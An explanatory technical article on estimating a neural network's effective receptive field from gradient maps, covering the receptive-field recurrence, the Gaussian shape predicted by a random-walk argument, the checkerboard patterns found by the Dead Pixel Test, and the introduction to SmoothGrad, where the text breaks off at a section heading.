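# Estimating a neural network's effective receptive field with gradients and SmoothGrad, and testing the result

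## What an effective receptive field is and why people estimate it

A neural network that turns one image into another computes each output pixel from some part of the input. The effective receptive field of an output pixel is the set of input locations that have a non-negligible influence on it. People estimate it to find out how far that influence reaches, for example how many kilometres of cloud affect one pixel of a weather map, or how much of a scan affects whether one pixel is labelled as kidney. They usually estimate it from a gradient, which measures how the output pixel responds to very small changes in the input.

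### Networks that produce an image

A network of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to known correct answers. The input is one or more grids of numbers, called channels, that cover the same area. A colour photograph has three. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller, 2020) describes a weather network called GREMLIN that takes four channels: three infrared channels from a satellite and a map of lightning. It outputs a single grid that estimates what ground radar would show over the same area, at 3 km per pixel.

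Convolution layers do most of the computation. Each one slides a small window of weights, called the kernel, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the values under the window by the weights, adds up the products over all channels and writes the sum into a new grid. A 3×3 kernel therefore combines a pixel with its eight neighbours. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves between positions, and a stride of 2 gives a grid half as wide and half as high. Pooling layers also shrink the grid, typically by replacing each 2×2 block with its largest value. The next 3×3 kernel then spans twice as many pixels of the earlier grid in each direction.

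Upsampling layers, with more convolutions between them, then enlarge the small grid to a full-size image. The half of the network that shrinks the image is called the encoder, and the half that enlarges it is the decoder. A U-Net, a popular design for outlining organs in medical scans, adds skip connections, which carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder.

### The theoretical receptive field

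Because each kernel is small, an output pixel may have a path to only part of the input. The theoretical receptive field is the set of all input locations with a path to that output pixel. It depends only on the architecture, so calculating its size doesn't require training or running the network.

Write $r_l$ for the width of the field at layer $l$ in input pixels, $k_l$ for that layer's kernel size and $s_l$ for its stride. Then

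$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1.$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the product of the earlier layers' strides. That product is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring cells of the layer's input, so each extra cell the kernel covers widens the field by that many pixels. Le and Borji (2017) give this formula in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* and apply it to part of a network for estimating body poses, where eleven layers produce a receptive field 400 pixels wide.

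Three rounds of 3×3 convolution and 2×2 pooling, a layout like that of GREMLIN's encoder, work out as follows:

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Field width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
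| Pooling 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 22 |

The third convolution adds four times as many pixels as the first, though its kernel is no bigger. The two pooling layers before it account for the difference.

In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) run the calculation backwards from the output, which gives 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 22 for this example and is a useful check. They also cover some harder cases. When several routes of different reach lead to the same output, the longest reach counts, provided the routes are aligned on the same centre. A dilated kernel, which has gaps between its weights, counts at its full span. Padding (the filler values around the edge of a grid) does not change the size of the field, but the fields of output pixels near the border include some filler. Batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, uses statistics from a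 whole layer during training, so the formula applies to networks that use it only after training.

The decoder's convolutions widen the receptive field further. In *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) report a receptive field of 48×48 pixels for GREMLIN's final layer, or 144×144 km at 3 km per pixel. They note that skip connections would not change this size.

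### The effective receptive field

A pixel can have a path to the output but little effect on it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2016) introduced the effective receptive field to separate pixels that have a noticeable impact from those that merely have a path.

They begin explaining the difference by counting the paths from each input pixel to the output. For a single row of pixels, three convolution layers with kernels three wide have a theoretical field seven pixels wide. The outermost pixel on each side has only one path to the output, since every layer has to pass its value as far inward as the kernel allows. The central pixel has seven paths, because its value can shift left and right and still end up in the middle. From one edge to the other, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1.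 On a two-dimensional image the counts multiply, giving 49 paths for the central pixel and one for each corner.

If every weight were one and the network had no other operations, influence would be proportional to these route counts. Real weights differ, and routes with negative weights can cancel routes with positive ones, so an input with more routes tends to have more influence but doesn't always. Luo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian.

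The effective field can be much smaller than the theoretical one. In a street-scene network that Luo and colleagues trained, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, while the effective field was about 100 before training and about 150 after it. Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution*, found a similar gap in a network that predicts how crystal grains grow in a metal. Its theoretical field was 35 pixels wide, and its effective field averaged 12.3 pixels in diameter, or 9.7% of the theoretical area. The effective sizes in both studies depend on the cutoff the researchers chose for "negligible", which Lan and colleagues set at 1% of the largest gradient.

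That gradient is a set of partial derivatives. For an output pixel $y$ and an input pixel $x$, the derivative $\partial y/\partial x$ is the change in $y$ per unit change in $x$, when the change in $x$ is very small. If raising $x$ by 0.001 raises $y$ by 0.002, the derivative is about 2. Computing the derivative at every input location gives a gradient map, an image of how sensitive the output pixel is to each location. Hilburn and colleagues averaged such maps over noisy copies of the input, a procedure called SmoothGrad.

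A derivative describes the effect of a small change, so a pixel with a derivative near zero can still matter when its value changes a lot. The map also usually depends on the input. In the metal network of Lan and colleagues, the map for a point on the boundary between two grains stretches along that boundary, while the map for a point where several grains meet is broader and more dispersed.

Papers use "effective receptive field" to mean different things. Le and Borji use it for the theoretical receptive field, which is calculated with the recurrence, and remark that people confuse the terms. *IDSD* (2026), a paper on splitting signals into components, still computes an "effective" field from kernel sizes and strides. Readers may therefore need to check whether a reported effective receptive field was computed using the trained weights.

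### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The recurrence gives the input locations that can affect the output pixel. Which of them do affect it on real data depends on the trained weights and the inputs, and has to be measured. Which locations hold information the task needs depends on what the data shows, such as clouds or kidneys, and not on the network.

*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studies models that predict a function's value at new points from a handful of observed ones. It measures the share of a prediction's sensitivity that lies within a fixed distance of the point being predicted, and warns that an architecture able to use the whole input may not do so in practice. It also reports that on one benchmark a model seemed almost perfectly local, with 99% of its sensitivity close by, but its gradient had nearly vanished everywhere,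 so the percentage reflected little more than numerical noise. Rescaling a map of gradients that are weak everywhere can make it look like a small receptive field.

Answering the third question requires a different kind of experiment. Hilburn and colleagues retrained GREMLIN with 1×1 kernels instead of 3×3 ones, so that no output pixel could use information from neighbouring pixels. Using one infrared channel, this restricted network found none of the strong radar echoes in a representative scene, while the 3×3 network found 24% of them using the same channel. The neighbourhood therefore holds information that the single pixel lacks, but this comparison doesn't show how far out the useful information extends.

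The amount of surrounding context a network needs varies a great deal with the task. In *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024) trained ten U-Nets on drawn shapes and medical scans. The networks had theoretical fields from 54 to 570 pixels, and all had about 31 million weights. The smallest field gave perfect results when the shapes were filled in, but the network needed a larger one when the images showed only outlines and it still had to mark the whole interior. A black pixel inside an outline looks exactly like a black pixel outside it, so the network can tell them apart only by using the outline, which is some distance away. Likewise, the smallest field came close to the best score for lungs, which stand out by contrast on an X-ray, while results for fetal heads, kidneys, nerves and thyroids all improved with a larger field.

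A network can have a small effective field even when distant pixels are useful, because it may be too shallow to reach them or may have failed to learn how to use them. Lan and colleagues show a way to check whether depth is the limit. They trained increasingly deep networks on the same grain-growth data and found that the effective field grew at first and then levelled off. It levelled off at a larger size for networks that had to predict further ahead, as one would expect if changes spread outward over time. Prediction error fell steeply until the field levelled off and slowly afterwards. They conclude that the physics in the data limits the field's size. That seems right for this system, although the deeper networks also had more weights, which could explain part of the fall in error.

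### One output pixel against one class score

Many readers will have seen gradient maps used as saliency maps for image classifiers. A classifier reduces a photograph to one score per class, and the saliency map shows how sensitive one of those scores, such as the score for "dog", is to each pixel. The calculation is much the same as for an output pixel, but a class score belongs to the whole image and has no position in it. A saliency map therefore has no natural centre, and people use it to see which content the score depended on, such as the dog or the lawn.

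An output pixel has a position, so its map has a centre to measure from and, in a purely convolutional network, a box outside which every derivative is exactly zero. Distance and extent are therefore meaningful, and one can align the maps of many output pixels and compare them. The box is rarely useful in classifiers. Araujo and colleagues list theoretical receptive fields from 195 pixels for AlexNet up to 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, and observe that the field usually covers the entire input image in the more recent networks on their list.

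A network that outlines organs gives each output pixel its own class score, so the gradient map for one pixel's score is a receptive-field map. Summing the scores over the whole organ before taking the gradient would combine thousands of fields with different centres, and the result would no longer show how far any one of them reaches.

### What rests on the estimate

The most common decision is how deep to make the network. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn advise asking a meteorologist for a rough estimate of the spatial context that matters, then choosing an architecture whose theoretical receptive field is at least that big, preferably by the end of the encoder. Since the effective field tends to be smaller, they then expect some trial and error with larger fields. However, when Hilburn and colleagues added layers to GREMLIN, the network began to overfit, meaning that it fit its training examples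 more closely but did worse on new ones.

An estimate also helps people choose the input size. People often cut large images into tiles to fit them into memory, and an output pixel near the edge of a tile loses part of its context. With a field 48 pixels wide, this affects a margin of about 24 pixels, or roughly a third of the output pixels in a 256×256 tile. If the effective field were only half as wide, the share would drop to about 18%, and the tiles would need less overlap.

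A field with a fixed width in pixels covers less of the scene as image resolution increases. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), which studies agents that learn to act from images, uses the receptive-field recurrence to calculate what fraction of the image can affect a single feature. *Efficient identification of critical regions via Flow Matching-based Monte Carlo initialization* (2025) uses a U-Net to generate states of a physical system on a lattice. The network's theoretical field reaches about 19 sites in each direction. When the researchers applied the network to larger lattices without retraining, it underestimated a quantity that depends on order across the whole system.

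Another reason to estimate a receptive field is to find out whether a model can use a whole object at once. It cannot if the object is larger than the theoretical field. A hurricane several hundred kilometres across, for example, does not fit into GREMLIN's 144 km field. Hilburn and colleagues, who built the network for summer thunderstorms, write that hurricanes and large weather fronts would probably need a deeper one. A storm 100 km across does fit, but the effective field is needed to tell whether the trained network uses all of it.

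A network does not always need a receptive field that covers the whole object. For most of the low-contrast organs that Loos and colleagues tested, accuracy stopped improving once the theoretical receptive field reached a size slightly smaller than the organ.

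## Computing the gradient map of one output pixel, and the shape to expect

Any software that can train a neural network can also compute a gradient map. Training uses back-propagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Luo and colleagues start the same algorithm from a single output pixel instead of the error, and run it all the way back to the input.

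### The procedure

Write $y_{c,i,j}$ for the chosen output pixel, in channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $x_{d,u,v}$ for the input values. With an error $L$, back-propagation computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{d,u,v}} = \sum_{c',i',j'} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{c',i',j'}}\,\frac{\partial y_{c',i',j'}}{\partial x_{d,u,v}}.$$

This sum mixes the influence of every output pixel. If $\partial L/\partial y$ is 1 for the chosen pixel and 0 for all the others, only $\partial y_{c,i,j}/\partial x_{d,u,v}$ remains, which is the derivative to plot. The steps are:

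1. Put the network in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which disables random units during training, and makes batch normalisation use stored statistics.
2. Choose an output pixel and channel. A pixel near the centre is the usual choice, because its theoretical field is less likely to run off the edge of the image.
3. Run the network on one input.
4. Set the incoming gradient to 1 at the chosen pixel and 0 everywhere else, and back-propagate to the input.
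5. Combine the input channels, so that each location has one number.
6. Repeat with many inputs, keeping the same output pixel, and average the maps.

In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, this takes a few lines:

```python
model.eval()
total = 0
for image in images:                 # shape (1, channels, height, width)
    x = image.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    y = model(x)
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(y[0, c, i, j], x)
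    total = total + g.abs().sum(dim=1)[0]
gradient_map = total / len(images)
```

Differentiating the single number `y[0, c, i, j]` has the same effect as setting the ones and zeros by hand. Each input needs one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels it has. Changing the pixels one at a time would take 65,536 forward passes for a single-channel 256×256 image.

Every derivative outside the theoretical receptive field should be exactly zero, which provides a quick check on the code. If some aren't, the indices may be wrong, batch normalisation may still be in training mode, or the network may contain a layer that uses the whole image.

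A map from one input is usually patchy. Most networks follow each convolution with a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Wherever a ReLU outputs zero, no gradient passes back through it. Max pooling also blocks some of the gradient, because it passes gradient only to the largest value in each block. Different inputs block the gradient in different places, so averaging their maps fills the gaps. Wang and Xi (2025) average over 1,000 images in *UniConvNet*. SmoothGrad instead averages over noisy copies of one input.

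Averaging the maps can also hide the shape of individual fields. In the metal network of Lan and colleagues, the elongated fields along grain boundaries point in all directions, so an average over many of them would look round. In *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, Lee, Lee and Kang (2026) measure the width of the field separately for each of 5,000 photographs and then average the widths. This avoids blending fields of different shapes, but a single width doesn't show direction.

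### Which output to differentiate

Many networks end with a function that limits the output's range, and the gradient can be taken from the value before or after that function. The most obvious problem arises with a final ReLU, where the whole map is zero if the chosen pixel's output is zero. This happened in some of the random networks that Luo and colleagues tested. The output may still depend on the input, because a larger change to the input could raise the output above zero.

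A sigmoid turns a score $z$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Taking the gradient of $p$ instead of $z$ multiplies the whole map by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. This doesn't change the shape of a single map, but in an average over inputs, a map with $p = 0.5$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.99$.

A softmax, which turns several class scores into probabilities that add up to one, does change the shape. The gradient of one class's probability is

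$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right),$$

so the other classes' maps enter with a minus sign. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, avoid this by differentiating the score before the softmax. For measuring reach, that is usually the better choice. The final output makes sense when the question is about the number that people will actually use, but then one should check how many of the maps are close to zero.

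The map also depends on which output channel is differentiated. In a network that labels organs, the natural choice is the score of one organ. A hidden layer may have hundreds of channels and no obvious one to choose. Averaging the channels before differentiating takes only one backward pass, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Computing a map for every channel and averaging the magnitudes avoids this cancellation but takes one backward pass per channel. Differentiating the channel with the largest value also takes only one backward pass, but that channel can change from one input to the next, so an average over inputs can mix maps of different channels.

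### Combining input channels and signs

Suppose a weather network responds to the difference between two infrared channels. At some location, its derivative is +0.5 for one channel and −0.5 for the other. Adding them gives zero, so the location seems to have no influence. Adding absolute values gives 1, and taking the largest absolute value gives 0.5. The signed sum is the response when both channels rise together by one unit, but for an effective receptive field, a location matters if any of its channels does, so absolute values are the safer choice.

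The sum of absolute values favours locations where many channels have some effect, while the maximum picks out the strongest channel. Both depend on the channels' units. A derivative per kelvin is hard to compare with a derivative per lightning flash, and the channel with the larger derivatives per unit will dominate. Multiplying each derivative by the typical variation of its channel makes them comparable. If the network receives standardised inputs, derivatives with respect to those inputs already include this scaling.

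The same problem occurs when we average over inputs. For example, across four inputs, pixel A might have derivatives of 3, 2, 3 and 2, and pixel B might have 1, −1, 1 and −1.

| Average | Pixel A | Pixel B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Positive-only | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Absolute | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Squared | 6.5 | 1 | 15% |

Pixel B affects the output every time, but its signed gradients average to zero. If A is near the centre of the field and B is near its edge, the choice of average changes how far the field seems to extend.

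A positive-only average sets negative derivatives to zero before averaging. An input pixel whose derivative is always negative therefore gets a value of zero, even though it influences the output. If positive and negative derivatives are equally common and equally large at every pixel, the positive-only average is half the average of the absolute values, and the map has the same shape.

Squaring the gradients makes strong pixels stand out more. If the absolute map is a Gaussian, the squared map is also a Gaussian, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Two studies of the same network can therefore report widths that differ by about 40% because one squared its gradients. Taking the square root after averaging the squares restores the original scale.

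### The Dead Pixel Test

Kim and colleagues applied a positive-only recipe to nine image classifiers from the ResNet family, which have short skip connections around every few layers. They started from the central position of the last feature map, a 7×7 grid, and used bird photographs of 224×224 pixels as input. With $A_k$ for the value in channel $k$ at that position, their calculation is

$$F = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_k A_k, \qquad G_{u,v} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{d,u,v}}, \qquad R_{u,v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{images}} \max(0,\, G_{u,v}).$$

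They average over the feature channels, differentiate, average over the three colours, discard negative values, and only then average over images. Averaging over images first would let positive and negative values cancel. To avoid this, they recommend processing one image at a time. Larger batches also work if the code keeps a separate gradient for each image and discards the negatives before averaging across images.

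With their recipe, positive and negative gradients can still cancel in the two earlier averages, over feature channels and over colours. If signs are equally mixed everywhere, this only makes the map fainter. If the channels have the same sign near the centre but mixed signs further out, the field will look narrower than it is.

The maps looked like a Gaussian with a checkerboard pattern inside it. Adjacent pixels could have very different gradients, and Kim and colleagues call the weak ones partially dead. They traced the pattern to layers with an odd kernel size and a stride of 2. When a kernel three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so every other pixel contributes to two windows and the rest contribute to one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls in one, two or four windows. A 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2 produces a more extreme pattern because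 it reads only one pixel in four. Several such layers in a row reinforce the pattern.

To test this explanation, they enlarged the odd kernels by adding a row and a column of zeros, so a 3×3 kernel became 4×4 and the network initially computed exactly what it did before. They then continued training so the new weights could take on useful values, and the checkerboard disappeared.

Removing the unevenness in the response lowered accuracy on a standard set of object photographs by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points in the three networks tested. But on a task where the network had to tell whether a small square at a random place was black or red, the modified networks learned faster, passing 90% accuracy 13 to 18 training rounds earlier on average. An uneven response makes it harder to separate a small signal's strength from its position.

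A checkerboard in a gradient map may therefore reflect how the network really responds, and averaging over more images will not remove it. It also makes small details harder to interpret, because one pixel may have twice the gradient of its neighbour due to the stride rather than the scene. A 2×2 pooling layer with a stride of 2 doesn't create this imbalance, because each pixel falls in exactly one window.

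### Why the map should look like a Gaussian

Luo and colleagues derive the overall shape from a simple network with $n$ convolution layers, one channel, a stride of 1, no ReLU, and every weight equal to one. A square kernel of ones spreads values independently along rows and columns, so following a single row is enough. Within that row, back-propagation through each layer spreads each gradient value evenly over the $k$ positions under the kernel.

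With a kernel two pixels wide, each step back adds every value to its neighbour:

| Layers crossed | Gradient along the row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 |

These are the binomial coefficients. After $n$ layers, the gradient at position $t$ is

$$o(t) = \binom{n}{t},$$

the coefficient of $z^t$ in $(1+z)^n$. As $n$ grows, the coefficients approach the shape of a Gaussian. With 20 layers, the theoretical field is 21 pixels wide. The central gradient is 184,756 and the outermost is 1, and the middle five pixels hold 74% of the total.

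For wider kernels, backpropagation can be treated as a random walk. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them behave like probabilities. Going back through one layer then moves a walker by a random number of pixels between 0 and $k-1$, and the gradient at an input pixel is proportional to the probability that the walker ends there after $n$ moves. The walker's final position is the sum of $n$ independent moves, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is approximately Gaussian when $n$ is large.

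The theorem also gives the width. If all moves from 0 to $k-1$ are equally likely, the variance of one move is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} m^2 - \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} m\right)^2 = \frac{k^2-1}{12}.$$

Variances of independent moves add up, so after $n$ layers the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For 20 layers with kernels three pixels wide, $\sigma = \sqrt{20 \times 8/12} \approx 3.7$ pixels. The theoretical width is $1 + 20 \times 2 = 41$ pixels. About 95% of a Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of its centre, so nearly all the influence along a row comes from about the middle 15 pixels. The central pixel of the row has about 377 million routes to the output, compared with one for each end pixel.

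| Layers | Kernel width | Theoretical width | σ | 4σ as a share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 1.8 | 66% |
| 20 | 3 | 41 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 80 | 3 | 161 | 7.3 | 18% |
| 5 | 9 | 41 | 5.8 | 56% |

Making the network four times as deep only doubles $\sigma$, while the theoretical width grows almost fourfold. The effective field grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so its share of the theoretical field shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Kernel size has a stronger effect than depth. Five layers with kernels nine wide have the same theoretical field as 20 layers with kernels three wide, but their $\sigma$ is more than 1.5 times as large.

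Kernels with unequal positive weights also produce a Gaussian, whose width depends on the variance of the weighted moves. If the weights are larger on one side, the centre shifts toward that side by the same amount in every layer.

### Random weights

Real kernels have negative weights, which can't act as probabilities. Luo and colleagues handle untrained kernels, whose weights are random with a mean of zero, by analyzing the variance of the gradient instead of the gradient itself.

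Each gradient value is a sum of values from the layer above, multiplied by weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. Averaged over many random networks, the result is zero at every pixel. The variance doesn't cancel. If the weights have variance $C$ and are independent of the gradients, then along one row

$$\operatorname{Var}[g_{p-1}(t)] = C\sum_{a=0}^{k-1}\operatorname{Var}[g_p(t+a)],$$

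where $g_p$ is the gradient at layer $p$. Apart from the constant $C$, this is the earlier calculation with every weight equal to one, so the variance has the Gaussian shape. The gradient map of a single random network is a speckle of positive and negative values that are typically large near the centre and small near the edge.

The formula for $\sigma$ therefore describes squared gradients. The typical magnitude of a gradient is the square root of the variance, so its profile is wider by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For the 20-layer example, a map of absolute gradients would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 pixels, compared with 3.7 for squared gradients. Comparing a measured map with the formula requires either using squared gradients or multiplying the formula's $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{2}$.

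After training, the gradient's mean may no longer be zero. The average squared gradient equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* treats its gradient measure as equivalent to the one in Luo and colleagues only while the mean is negligible. Averaging signed gradients over inputs also differs from averaging them over random networks. A single trained network has fixed weights, so its signed average over inputs can show a clear pattern, but it will still miss any pixel whose effect changes sign from input to input.

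### Where the assumptions fail

The random-walk argument assumes that all layers use the same weights. The variance version only requires the layers' weight variances to be similar, up to a constant factor. Luo and colleagues leave a full analysis of kernels with negative weights to future work. They also point out that the central limit theorem concerns the distribution as a whole. The gradient at any single pixel can therefore depart from the curve, as it does in a checkerboard pattern.

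A ReLU multiplies each gradient by 1 or 0, depending on whether its input was positive. Luo and colleagues assume that half the units are active and that which ones are active is independent of the weights and gradients. The variance then shrinks by a constant factor in each layer and keeps its shape. They give this factor as 1/4, but it should be 1/2, the average square of a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The error doesn't affect the shape. In a trained network, the active units depend on what is in the image, so the independence assumption fails and the map can follow edges and objects. Sigmoid and tanh units are nearly linear when the weights are small, but become hard to analyse as training makes the weights larger.

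**Skip connections.** Luo and colleagues find that skip connections make the effective field smaller. A short skip lets the walker stay where it is. If half the gradient variance takes the skip in each of 20 layers, the variance of each move halves, and $\sigma$ falls from 3.7 to 2.6 pixels. With many layers, the total displacement is still roughly Gaussian. In a U-Net, long skips let some routes cross only a few layers, while others go down through the whole encoder and back. The map is then likely to combine a narrow peak with a much broader base, which a single Gaussian would fit poorly.

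**Stride and dilation.** After a layer with a stride of 2, each move in later layers covers twice as many input pixels. A kernel with gaps also makes its moves longer. With $s_i$ for the strides and $d_l$ for the dilation factor, which is 1 for an ordinary kernel, the variances add up as

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \frac{k_l^2-1}{12}\; d_l^2 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\right)^2.$$

For the encoder with three rounds of 3×3 convolution and 2×2 pooling, whose theoretical field is 22 pixels wide, this gives a $\sigma$ of about 4.4 pixels if the pooling layers take averages. Four standard deviations then cover 80% of the theoretical width. In a network this shallow, the effective field may not be much smaller than the theoretical one. The last convolution and pooling layers together contribute about three quarters of the variance, and with so few long moves in the sum, there is less reason to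 expect the map to be close to Gaussian.

*How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) includes an extreme case in which the stride equals the kernel size. The windows never overlap, so each input pixel has exactly one route to the output. With equal weights, the gradient map is a flat box that fills the theoretical receptive field, and each layer multiplies its width by the kernel size.

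Luo and colleagues tested stride and dilation by replacing three layers in a stack of 15. Layers with stride 2 enlarged the effective field considerably, as did layers with dilations of 2, 4 and 8. The dilated network's field was rectangular, and the variance sum suggests that the layer with a dilation of 8 caused this shape. The predicted $\sigma$ rises from 3.2 to 8.0 pixels, and that layer contributes two thirds of the new total variance. It moves the walker 8 pixels left, 8 pixels right or not at all, which places three copies of a narrower bell curve side by side and makes the top flatter and the sides steeper.

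### The experiments of Luo and colleagues

The maps in Luo and colleagues match the Gaussian closely for networks without ReLU, whether the weights are equal or random. Adding ReLU to the random networks makes maps averaged over 20 runs somewhat less regular. Maps averaged over 100 runs, with new weights and random inputs, look much more Gaussian.

They also measured how the effective field grows with the number of layers, $n$. The theory predicts growth as $\sqrt{n}$, which appears as a line with a slope of 0.5 on a plot with logarithmic axes. The measured slope was 0.56, so doubling the number of layers made the effective field about 47% larger, compared with the predicted 41%. For the effective field's share of the theoretical field, the predicted slope was −0.5 and the measured slope was −0.43.

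The two slopes count as one piece of evidence. The theoretical width grows almost in proportion to depth, so dividing by it lowers the slope by about 1, from 0.56 to −0.44. This result is close to the prediction for untrained networks.

Luo and colleagues then trained two ResNets. One classified the 32×32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. It had 17 residual blocks, groups of layers with a skip connection around them, and no pooling or strides. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, but its effective field did not fill the image before training. The effective field grew substantially during training and still did not fill the image at the end, when the network's test accuracy was 89%.

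The other network was trained on street scenes from the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks and halved the resolution four times. During training, its effective receptive field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels wide, or from roughly 20% to 30% of the theoretical width.

The theory for random weights doesn't predict this growth. One possible reason is that training strengthens the convolutions relative to the skip connections, so more of the gradient would spread to neighboring positions at each layer, but Luo and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that the usual starting weights make the effective receptive field too small, and that training has to enlarge it.

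They tried to widen the field by starting with larger weights at the edges of each kernel and smaller ones in the middle. Putting all the weight in the four corners gives the widest possible field. For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, that would raise $\sigma$ only from 3.7 to 4.5 pixels, and they found that so many zero weights made learning slow. A milder version sped up training by 30% in a few cases, but the benefit was not always significant. They considered changes to the architecture, such as dilation, more promising.

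### Does the shape hold in trained networks?

Tomasini and colleagues offer a reason why it might. They found that training made many of the kernels smoother in VGG11, a plain stack of convolutions with no skip connections. This happened in layers 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10, and in every layer but the first on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. A perfectly smooth kernel has equal weights, and the random-walk argument works best when weights are equal.

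They studied that case by training networks on the simple task of deciding whether two lit pixels are closer together than a set distance. Most of the trained kernels became nearly uniform. In a network of uniform kernels with a stride of 1, a single lit pixel spreads into a Gaussian whose width grows as the square root of depth. This follows influence forwards from an input pixel instead of backwards from an output pixel, but the steps are the same. The kernels in the photograph networks were only partly smooth, so the result is weaker evidence about networks of that kind.

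Kim and colleagues tested the shape by fitting a two-dimensional Gaussian to the averaged map of each of their nine classifiers. The fits had $R^2$ values from 0.785 to 0.954, where 1 is a perfect match. After further training on a different set of photographs, the range was 0.907 to 0.963. The averaged maps are therefore roughly Gaussian, and the checkerboard accounts for part of the mismatch. However, a high $R^2$ mostly reflects the large values near the centre, so the fit could still be poor in the faint outer part, where one has to decide how far the field extends.

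The worst fit was for ResNet-34, with a fitted $\sigma$ of about 96 pixels. The images were 224 pixels wide, so their edges were little more than one standard deviation from the centre, and only the middle of the curve was available for the fit.

Their results disagree more clearly with the predicted growth. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 had fitted widths of about 64, 60 and 60 pixels, although growth with the square root of depth would make ResNet-152's width about 1.7 times ResNet-50's. The image edge probably did not stop the growth, since the same method gave a much larger width for ResNet-34. Lan and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off with depth in their metal networks. The $\sqrt{n}$ rule seems to describe untrained networks better than trained ones.

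Receptive field size was also a poor guide to accuracy. ResNet-152 and a wider version of ResNet-50 both classified about 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly, though their theoretical fields were 1,451 and 427 pixels wide. Their effective fields were both about 60 pixels wide. ResNet-34 had the largest effective field of the nine networks and the second-lowest accuracy.

More recently, Lee and colleagues measured absolute gradients at the end of each stage of ResNet-50, where a stage is a group of layers that work at the same resolution. The field's standard deviation grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next, while the stride between stages was 2. That agrees with the variance sum, in which each stage doubles the length of the moves and adds some new ones. The measurement doesn't test the field's shape, because they assume it is Gaussian.

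Wang and Xi compare the shapes of these maps across newer designs. In ResNet-101, which uses small kernels, influence fades steadily from the centre outwards. SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, which use very large kernels, have much wider fields that do not follow the Gaussian pattern, with strong influence in unexpected places or nearly equal influence at different distances. This fits the random-walk argument, since a few very long moves can dominate the sum. Wang and Xi judge the shapes by eye from coloured bands, so their comparison is less precise than the fits of Kim and colleagues.

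They also argue that a Gaussian shape near the centre matters more for accuracy than a large field. Their own network combines kernels of 7, 9 and 11 pixels to keep that shape and reaches 84.2% on ImageNet, against 82.5% for SLaK-T, which has a field of similar size. But these networks differ in many other ways. They also describe UniRepLKNet-T's field as larger and less Gaussian than SLaK-T's, yet UniRepLKNet-T is more accurate, at 83.2%.

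## Averaging gradients over noisy inputs with SmoothGrad

Averaging gradients over many images shows an output pixel's typical receptive field, but not its field for any one image. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of one image to produce a smoother map for that image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers, and it works the same way for an output pixel.

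### Why raw gradients look noisy

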